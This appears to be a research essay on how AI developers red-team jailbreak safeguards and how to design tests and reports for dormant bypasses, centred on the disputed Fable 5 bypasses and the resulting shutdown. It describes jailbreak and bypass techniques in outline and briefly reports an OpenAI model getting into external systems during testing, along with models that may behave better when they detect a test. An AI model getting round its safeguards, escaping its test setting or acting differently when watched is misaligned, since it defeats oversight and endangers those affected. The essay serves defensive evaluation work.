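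Other testers got further. AISI attacked the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

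The company Trajectory Labs found a way to make Opus 4.8, behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. A retest with the original attack would presumably have been clean, so checking an update only with exact copies of old jailbreaks can miss attacks that would work again after a few days of changes.

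Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and said it would quickly update them if a universal jailbreak became public. The clean result covered only universal jailbreaks, and the company knew of several narrower jailbreaks when it released the model.

### The reports and the shutdown

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got Fable 5 to give useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

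Anthropic also argued that Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal without defeating the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Even on that account, one layer of protection failed. Whether the whole system failed depends on how dangerous the answers were, and readers can't judge that from the published screenshots unless they know what a less protected model would have said. Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content, but such a review can only find misuse that the company's methods can detect.

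Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found another way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how one could be exploited. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

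Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this sequence of events. Hall, writing for 0DIN, instead blames the publicity around Pliny's post for the government's order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### A bypass that weaker models could match

Anthropic's main defence was that the Amazon researchers had gained nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. When the company repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models it asked for the exploit demonstration produced it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

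Anthropic also said that it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It considers a jailbreak minor if it only gets these requests through, because the dangerous ones are still blocked. The company put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this category.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid. Willison (2026) quotes her account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped repair it, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that removing the ability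 would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

This defence is open to a reasonable objection. The classifiers existed to block certain requests, the model had refused one of them, and the researchers got much the same help anyway. That fits the usual meaning of a bypass, even if the result was harmless, and Anthropic itself calls it a "reported bypass". Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, which is evidence about the harm but doesn't show that the safeguard worked.

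The comparison with weaker models also can't show whether the technique would unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 has, because it involved flaws that every model can exploit. Testers would have to try the technique on much harder flaws to find out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account doesn't describe a test on harder flaws.

Independent researchers also thought headline results understated the remaining weaknesses. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. According to its abstract, both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. This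 fits what happened before the launch, when known public jailbreaks failed completely in one partner's tests while AISI's experts broke through in hours.

Anthropic seems right that the Amazon report revealed little danger, and its critics also seem right that a safeguard had failed. The bug bounty could not have settled either point, because it used offensive tasks, such as writing ransomware or taking over a target system, and help with repairing code would not have counted as a success. The bounty therefore did not test for the kind of event that took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

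Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, and variations on it might get through more often. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming than the old one did.

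### A scale for severity

The dispute lasted partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a developer or government should act. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
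|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

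The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the formula underestimates the danger, for example because the jailbreak revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

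This last rule would settle the Amazon case in Anthropic's favour. If widely available models can do everything the jailbroken model did, the gain is zero and the finding is informational. The rule is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is less useful for judging whether safeguards work, because the same technique could score zero on an easy task and much higher on a hard one that nobody tried.

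Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak with the same result would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

Ratings can also rise without any change in the jailbreak. If someone publishes a secret method, its discoverability goes from zero to the maximum. If an old method still works after an update makes the model more capable, the capability gain may go up. A bypass that a developer rated as minor and left open can therefore become serious later. Each rating needs a date and model name, and probably a review after each update.

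The new scale and the June announcement's older standard would treat a secret universal jailbreak differently. In July 2026, a researcher claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it, so the public can't check whether it works. If it does, the older standard would count it as a failure regardless of who knows about it. The new scale would give it a zero for discoverability as long as a trusted person kept it confidential, which would lower its total. That makes sense as a measure of immediate risk, but it gives little weight to the possibility that someone else finds the same method and tells no one.

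The scale is an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism. Even with a finished version, people could still dispute the ratings, since raters have to judge what existing tools can do and how much an answer would help an expert. The draft doesn't say that raters should be independent of the developer.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

The safeguards that testers attacked in June soon changed. Besides introducing the new cyber classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which produced the large cut in false alarms announced in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no results from new jailbreak attempts. Earlier clean results for biology therefore apply to a classifier no longer in use.

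Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with two changes in what counts as a failure. First, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for this model, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. The company's example is a universal jailbreak that is easy to discover and use on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra ability. A universal jailbreak that takes months to find might not qualify, so this claim is weaker than the one made in June. But Trajectory Labs looked for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5.1 and found none.

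The other change is in what the safeguards try to block. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for security flaws, and Anthropic's policy also permits inputs that demonstrate a flaw without being a working exploit. Much of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 in June would therefore no longer count as a bypass. A drop in reported jailbreaks could come entirely from the new rules.

The tests by Trajectory Labs show most clearly how much depends on the rules. Its team spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the answers in all 11 cases. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the requests were individually harmless, and Fable 5.1 was never given the overall goal. In four of those ten, the testers still ended up with a working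 exploit after a weaker model supplied the crucial steps.

The same 74 hours produced 11 failures by the testers' first count, four if a failure means an attacker ends up with a working exploit, and none under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done comparable work without Fable 5.1's help. If so, zero is a fair count of the harm Fable 5.1 added, but the company doesn't report testing this. It could easily do so by giving a weaker model the same four tasks and the same amount of human help.

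One layer of protection got slightly worse in Fable 5.1. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages without the extra classifiers. With no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), 94.7% of its answers were harmless, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat site, both models scored 99.5%. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, testing only the finished product would have missed the decline. The decline could matter to companies that build products on the model and write weaker system prompts. Anthropic grades the answers strictly, and some that it marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use.

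Anthropic now offers Claude Fable 5.2, which it calls its most capable model for technical work. Most of the bounty hours from June went into attacks on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since changed at least the safeguards and the model behind them. Those hours are still useful evidence of how hard that kind of safeguard is to break, but claims about Fable 5.2 require tests of that model.

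## Designing tests for dormant bypasses

No test can prove that a model has no dormant bypass, but a developer can design its tests so that people know how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Suppose a company about to release a model wants to know whether any serious bypass would let users get help breaking into computer networks.

### Define the failure first

Before anyone attacks the model, the company should write down what it will count as a failure. It might define a serious bypass as a single method that gets usable answers to at least six of eight set tasks and works for someone with no inside information. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teams should test against clear product safety specifications before abstract ethical principles, and should prioritize realistic attackers.

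Without a written definition, the company could choose one that suits the result. For example, Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1 produced 11, four or no failures, depending on the rules.

The definition shouldn't exclude complicated jailbreaks just because they might make a model's answers worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting.

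The company should also decide in advance how strong the evidence has to be. Kaur derives the threshold from the stakes:

*τ* = 1/(*L* × *O*)

Here *O* is the prior odds that the model is unsafe, and *L* is how many times worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. A clean result is strong enough if it multiplies the odds by *τ* or less. If *L* is 100, *τ* is 0.01 when the prior odds of a serious bypass are even, and about 0.001 when they are nine to one in favor. The higher odds are probably more realistic, because AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it attacked.

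This step takes almost no effort, although it may commit the company to a conclusion it doesn't like. However, a precise definition leaves out failures nobody expected. The bug bounty before Fable 5's release did not count help with repairing code as a failure, the behavior that later led to the shutdown. Testers should therefore keep a separate record of anything that looks wrong but falls outside the definition.

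### Plant failures to measure sensitivity

A clean result means little until the company knows how often its red team finds an existing bypass. It can measure this by planting bypasses, for example by training a copy of the model to comply under certain conditions or restoring a weakness it had fixed. In the example, the red team receives ten copies with one planted bypass each, mixed with untouched copies, and doesn't know which are which.

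The team finds seven of the ten, so the best estimate of its sensitivity is 70%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 60% to 79%, but the larger test would be much more expensive because each copy needs its own campaign.

Putting all ten bypasses into one copy would take less work, but the result could be misleading. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in code. One model found 70% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 15% when each file had nine. The paper suggests that models tend to give up after finding a few problems. Human red-teamers may behave differently, but they have less reason to keep looking once they have something to report.

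The untouched copies show how often the team reports a bypass that isn't there. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which evaluates tools for finding flaws in web applications, makes an even closer comparison by running each tool on both the flawed and repaired versions of a program. If the tool reports the same flaw in both, the finding in the repaired version is a false alarm. Because results vary from run to run, the paper also runs its own tool five times on some programs and reports how often one run finds a flaw, how often at least one of the five does, and how often all five do.

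Planted failures can also test the automated judge. Timm and colleagues had people check 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no true jailbreaks after a review of disputed cases. Their figure of 23.6% for missed jailbreaks therefore comes entirely from Grok and Gemini. The judge's miss rate is unknown for the models with the strongest safeguards, which are also the most likely to get a clean result.

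Some successful attacks never reach the judge. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that testing software often records an attempt as a failed attack when it couldn't score the attempt, for instance because of an error or an unsupported file type. If this happens to a share *u* of successful attacks, the recorded sensitivity drops from *s* to *s*(1 − *u*). With *s* at 70% and *u* at 20%, it would be 56%. The paper recommends a separate category for attempts that can't be scored. Testers who plant bypasses can at least notice the problem, because they know which attacks should have succeeded.

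Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

### Why real bypasses may be harder to find

The 70% figure applies to the planted bypasses. Real ones are probably harder to find, because before an outside red team starts, the developer has usually removed every bypass that its own methods could find. The planted bypasses haven't been through that search.

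Restoring real bypasses that the developer had fixed helps only in part, because somebody must already have found them. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a test built from 40 code changes that had introduced known flaws. Bug bounties, hired testers and the company's own engineers had found the flaws, and each source tends to find some kinds of flaw more than others. A tool could do well on such a test and still miss kinds that all three sources overlook.

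An average detection rate can also hide kinds of defects that a test always misses. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers planted 61 defects to see whether automated checks would let false claims pass verification. The checks stopped 47 of them, or 77%. They stopped all 44 defects of two kinds but none of the ten defects of two other kinds, which included tests that could never fail. After the researchers improved the checks, none of the planted defects got through. The repairs were useful, but they don't show that sensitivity is now 100%, because the researchers designed them around those defects.

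A red team that has seen the planted bypasses has the same problem, so the developer needs new ones for the next test. It would also help if outsiders designed them and included some kinds of attack the team has never practised, and if the developer reported the results for each kind separately. Even then, the team knows that some copies contain a bypass, as the auditors did in the experiments with planted behaviours, so it may search the copies harder than a finished product.

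Kaur also points out that the measured sensitivity will be too high if the real model recognises a test and behaves better than usual while the planted copies don't. Most of these problems make the estimate too high, so using the lower end of the interval is more cautious than using the 70%.

### Use teams that share nothing

Two teams now attack the real model in separate campaigns, and neither finds a serious bypass. If each campaign has sensitivity *s* and the testers verify every finding, so that false alarms don't count, then

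odds after = odds before × (1 − *s*)²

At 70% sensitivity, both teams would miss an existing bypass 9% of the time. Even odds therefore fall to 0.09 to one, which is a probability of about 8%. The result depends heavily on the sensitivity and the prior:

| Sensitivity of each campaign | Chance a serious bypass remains, from even prior odds | From prior odds of nine to one |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (upper end of the interval) | under 1% | 4% |
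| 70% (best estimate) | 8% | 45% |
| 35% (lower end of the interval) | 30% | 79% |

The same two clean campaigns can therefore leave the company anywhere from nearly certain that the model is safe to strongly suspecting that it isn't. They also fall short of the company's threshold. With *L* at 100 and a sensitivity of 70%, the company would need four clean campaigns if it started from even odds that the model is unsafe, and six if it started from odds of nine to one. At a sensitivity of 35%, it would need 11 and 16.

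The calculation assumes that the campaigns are independent. Starting the second one from scratch may not ensure this if both teams learned from the same public sources. Timm and colleagues compared random attacks with attacks put together by an expert, both using the same set of 67 techniques, and found that the two approaches agreed closely on where Grok and Gemini were weak, with a correlation of 0.93.

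Suppose one in five serious bypasses needs a technique that neither team knows, and each team finds 87.5% of the others. Each team's sensitivity is still 70%, but the chance that both miss a bypass is now 21%, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. If both teams find nothing, the probability that a bypass remains is about 18% if the prior odds of one were even, and 66% if they were nine to one. More campaigns by teams that also don't know the technique could never reduce these figures below 17% and 64%.

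Red-team results don't show whether the teams share a blind spot. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* demonstrates this problem with overlapping logs, which play the same role as overlapping red teams. The method's 95% intervals contained the true number of actions about 95% of the time when the logs lost records independently. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that another record also couldn't capture, the intervals contained the true number only 18.7% of the time but were hardly any wider. The paper concludes that people have to check the conditions for independence by reviewing how the system was set up, because the estimate won't reveal a violation.

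For red teams, that means checking who trained the testers, which tools they used and whether they talked to each other. Planted bypasses can also help. If two teams test the same ten and each misses three, they would miss the same three by chance only once in 120 times. A match would be strong evidence that their misses are not independent, either because the teams share a blind spot or because those three bypasses are hard for everyone.

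Keeping teams apart is wasteful, because each will spend time on ideas the other has already tried. Once both teams have finished, the company can make up some of the loss by letting them pool their notes and attack the model together. This joint campaign may well find something new, but a clean result from it shouldn't count as a third independent trial.

### Switch off the outer layers

So far, the teams have attacked the complete system. The company should also test the inner layers with the outer ones switched off, in a closed setting where nothing harmful can get out. This is the nearest equivalent of treatment interruption, because it shows what the model does without the protection that normally holds it back. The company can run this test on a copy, without risk to users, and repeat it as often as it likes.

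In the example, the teams switch off the classifiers and find four methods that get past refusal training. The classifiers block all four, so none of them bypasses the complete system. But the company now knows that its clean result depends on the classifiers to stop these attacks, and that loosening a filter could let them work. SecureBio found the same kind of weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose complete system had refused every request.

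OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how such tests work in practice. In repeated rounds from May 2025, AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI provided versions of the model with some of its guardrails removed, switched off selected safeguards, disabled account bans and let the testers read the reasoning of its monitoring systems. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI tested them again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

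Testing the layers separately isn't enough. Some of the weaknesses AISI found were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Each classifier might have passed its own test and still missed this content, because the content never reached it.

Weaknesses that seem harmless alone can also combine into a working attack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Its testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A red team should therefore record weaknesses that other protections currently block and retest them in combination.

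Some layers are easier to measure separately because they interfere with the rest of the test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of account bans. If the company keeps banning its red-teamers, they spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling them when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty instead. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the size of the penalty.

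The main drawback of switching off safeguards is the risk of an accident, especially with models that can act on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening network access controls and pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also announced a review of how outsiders test its models with safeguards lowered or internet access switched on, including when they must isolate the model, stop a test or report an incident.

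This kind of test can also make a system look worse than it is. Attackers may be unable to get through the outer layers to reach an inner weakness, just as tampering with a model's weights can recover knowledge that no prompt would. The company should report the result for each layer alongside the result for the complete system.

### Rerun old attacks and search for new ones

After updating the model, the company should rerun every stored attack, including the four that only the classifiers had blocked, and start a new search.

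Rerunning stored attacks takes little effort and can catch a bypass that has returned. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran a similar test after revising its safeguards, replaying a small set of situations in which one of its own AI agents had previously pursued misaligned actions. The new controls caught far more of these actions, and OpenAI considered the ones they missed low in severity.

But a replay can exaggerate how much safer a model has become, as 0DIN's counts may have done. *JailMeter* (2026) found that known jailbreak methods generally succeeded less often against newer models than against older ones, especially within the same family. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats fixed sets of attacks as useful for comparison, but argues that a red team should also discover new failures. It measures how much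 each discovery differs from known attacks.

An updated version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows why a new search matters. It compares three Claude models on the same harmful requests, using two kinds of automated attack. One rewrites a request persuasively and sends it once, and the other keeps adapting to the model's replies. A panel of five other AI models judged the apparent successes:

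| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The update from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 made the model much less resistant to persuasion, but it also cut the success rate of adaptive search on child-safety requests from about 10% to 5.5%.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could account for part of the increase. They argue that a better attacker should have raised the success rate of both attacks and wouldn't have made any category safer. This argument reasonably supports the direction of the change but not its size. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. This difference explains most of the gap between them in adaptive search but not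 in persuasion. The tests didn't cover all the protections a finished product may have.

The researchers could have avoided the problem by running the new attacker against Fable 5 as well. Developers should routinely test both old and new attacks on both the old and new models. If a new attack works on both models, the weakness predates the update and the earlier test missed it. If it works only on the new model, the update probably created the weakness.

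The company needs the result for each attack on each version, not just totals, to recognise a bypass that has returned. It should also try variations of the stored attacks, including after a repair, because a repair may be incomplete. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in software security research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

This step requires the company to keep old versions running and store working attacks, which would be valuable to a thief. If updates are frequent, the new search after each one has to be short, and a short search has low sensitivity.

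### How much earlier evidence still counts

The company doesn't have to start from nothing after each update. Suppose it estimates a probability *c* that the update left everything relevant to serious bypasses unchanged. If it did, the earlier result still holds. If not, the company goes back to its prior:

new probability = *c* × earlier result + (1 − *c*) × prior

If the earlier result was 8%, the prior was 50% and *c* is 80%, the new probability is about 17%. One new clean campaign with 70% sensitivity would lower that to about 6%. With prior odds of nine to one, the earlier 45% rises to 54% after the update. The weak point in this calculation is *c*, because nobody can measure it directly. The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a reason not to set it high without a retest.

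Some evidence carries over to a new model better than the rest. The definition of failure and the set tasks can usually stay the same. Clymer and colleagues note that a company has to measure how much time users lose to bans only once, as long as its identity checks don't change. Tests of a text filter remain relevant if the company replaces the model but keeps the filter, although the new model may write harmful answers in a form the filter handles less well. A probe of the model's internal activity needs new tests, because that activity changes with the model.

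The sensitivity estimate may also go out of date when the model changes. A team that found seven of ten bypasses planted in the old model might find fewer in a new one that better resists the team's usual methods. The company could check by planting a few bypasses in the new model, but with so few it could detect only a large drop in sensitivity.

If the company changes only the product, for example by allowing longer conversations or new kinds of files, the old results still apply to the old uses. They provide almost no evidence about the new uses, so the company should search those first.

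### Keep looking after release

After release, many more people can attack the model, and some of them will use methods the red team didn't have. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier clean results don't show how well those systems would have withstood it.

The company can treat each month without a confirmed bypass as further evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good its monitoring is. Suppose its staff, outside researchers and automated monitoring together have a 10% chance per month of noticing a serious bypass if one exists. Three months without a confirmed bypass then multiply the odds that one exists by 0.9³, or 0.73. That lowers the 8% estimate to 6% and the 79% estimate to 73%. The company could estimate the monthly chance by staging attacks and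 checking how many its monitoring catches, although this would not measure outsiders' willingness to report.

When someone finds a bypass, the company should run it on all the stored versions. This shows when the bypass first worked, so the company can calculate how long it went unnoticed. The company should also record when anyone first used the bypass, when it learned of the bypass, when the repair took effect and when variations stopped working.

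A flaw can take much longer to detect than to repair. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, but that doesn't show how long an attacker could have used them before then. *SoK* cites a study of ordinary software in which attacks on undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Even a very fast repair would make little difference to an attacker who had already used a flaw for most of a year.

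Continuous testing is expensive, so testing should be most frequent just after a release or update, much as HIV researchers test blood more often when the risk of rebound is higher. But testing can't stop if the first months pass without trouble, because new attack methods may appear at any time.

### A safety case that allows for failure

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, wrote one for a hypothetical company whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. They argue that even if the model has bypasses, finding one would take most amateurs too long, and that if the safeguards fail, the company can respond before the risk becomes too high.

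The red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how much time each additional answer takes. The company then estimates how much this would delay a real attempt:

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many an amateur would make per day, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. The chance of success at a given time is *p*₀ without safeguards and *p*ₛ with them. The formula means that safeguards delay the amateur's progress but don't otherwise change it.

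Suppose an amateur needs 90 answers for a 10% chance of success and can get three a day. Without safeguards, that takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 90 days. If half of such people would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that 10% chance to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

The company calculates the yearly risk by averaging the chance of success over how long people are willing to try, then multiplying it by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. It compares this with the risk if the model did not exist. A few extra hours of jailbreaking might deter people from a minor crime but not someone planning a project of several months. A red-team result can therefore be adequate for one kind of misuse but not for another.

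The argument depends on red-teamers being at least as good as the amateurs they represent. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with proven skills, paying them bonuses for successful attacks and making sure they own no shares in the company. The testers can use anything an amateur could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Planting bypasses would also be useful, because the company could then measure the team's skill directly instead of inferring it from credentials and pay.

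Testing continues after release, and the company commits to fixing a problem within one month of seeing the risk approach its limit. It can repair the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit.

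If the repair takes the full month, the company has about two months to notice the jailbreak. The argument could fail if an attacker kept the jailbreak secret for longer, so time to detection matters as much as time to repair. Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month period is arbitrary and that their approach probably fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. They also call the model a toy with very uncertain inputs, and it covers only amateurs with less than $30,000.

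The safety case still uses red-team results better than a simple pass or fail would, because it sets out what the company will do if the result turns out to be wrong. In the network example, the company would have to show that it would have enough time to notice a break-in and respond. That may be difficult, since a cyberattack can be over much faster than the months-long projects the safety case was designed for.

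### What to report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a clean red-team result. These are the main ones, filled in for the two campaigns before the update:

| Field | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Harm and type of attacker | Help with breaking into networks, for people without inside information |
| Procedure and unit of trial | Adaptive attack, with each campaign as one trial |
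| Trials and failures | Two campaigns, no serious bypass |
| Dependence between trials | Unknown, so the two are worth between one and two independent campaigns |
| Upper 95% limit | 78% of similar campaigns might succeed |
| Chance of finding a bypass in an unsafe model | 70% per campaign (35% to 93%), from ten planted bypasses |
| Chance of a finding in an acceptably safe model | About zero, if testers verify each finding |
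| Likelihood ratio of the clean result | 0.09, or 0.42 at the lower sensitivity |
| Threshold *τ*, with *L* at 100 | 0.01 from even odds, 0.001 from nine to one |
| Claim the result supports | The odds of a serious bypass fell about elevenfold, or only 2.4-fold at the lower sensitivity, which misses the threshold |

The other fields include the number of answers per prompt, the smallest difference the test could detect, how consistently the model handles rewordings, and how well it resists kinds of attack withheld from its developers. The report should also say how the tested requests differ from those the model receives in actual use. If the failure may be too rare for any affordable test to rule out, Kaur wants the developer to admit this and name the other evidence it relies on.

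Laboratories may know how many requests they sent, but they need separate tests to measure the success rates against unsafe and acceptably safe models. Kaur's claim that they already have all the necessary data is therefore too optimistic. A developer that can't fill in those fields should leave them blank, because a guess would make the likelihood ratio look more precise than it is.

The template also needs additions for dormant bypasses. A report should name the exact model and safeguards, give the results with outer layers switched off, list which stored attacks the testers reran, and count the attempts that nobody could score. After release, it should also state how long bypasses took to detect and repair.

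### Practice and requirements in 2026

Developers and outside testers already use parts of this design. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the ones users will get, and also requests versions without safety filters or safety training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers.

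There is less agreement on what counts as a pass. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents five principles as a step-by-step plan, and Clymer and colleagues follow that plan from defining the threat to the final safety case. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires models to resist a set of common jailbreaks, but its first version leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Neither is a legal requirement, and OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary.

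The research organisation GovAI says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. Its paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results for each major way they offer a model, since the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. In the example, two clean campaigns against the company's chat site would not cover customers who connect their own software to the model. The paper also recommends that companies explain how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.

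Reporting standards are developing too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmark tests in enough detail for outsiders to review them. Kaur looked at nine published reports on leading models, some several years old, and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine gave the information about dependence between trials needed to interpret the results.
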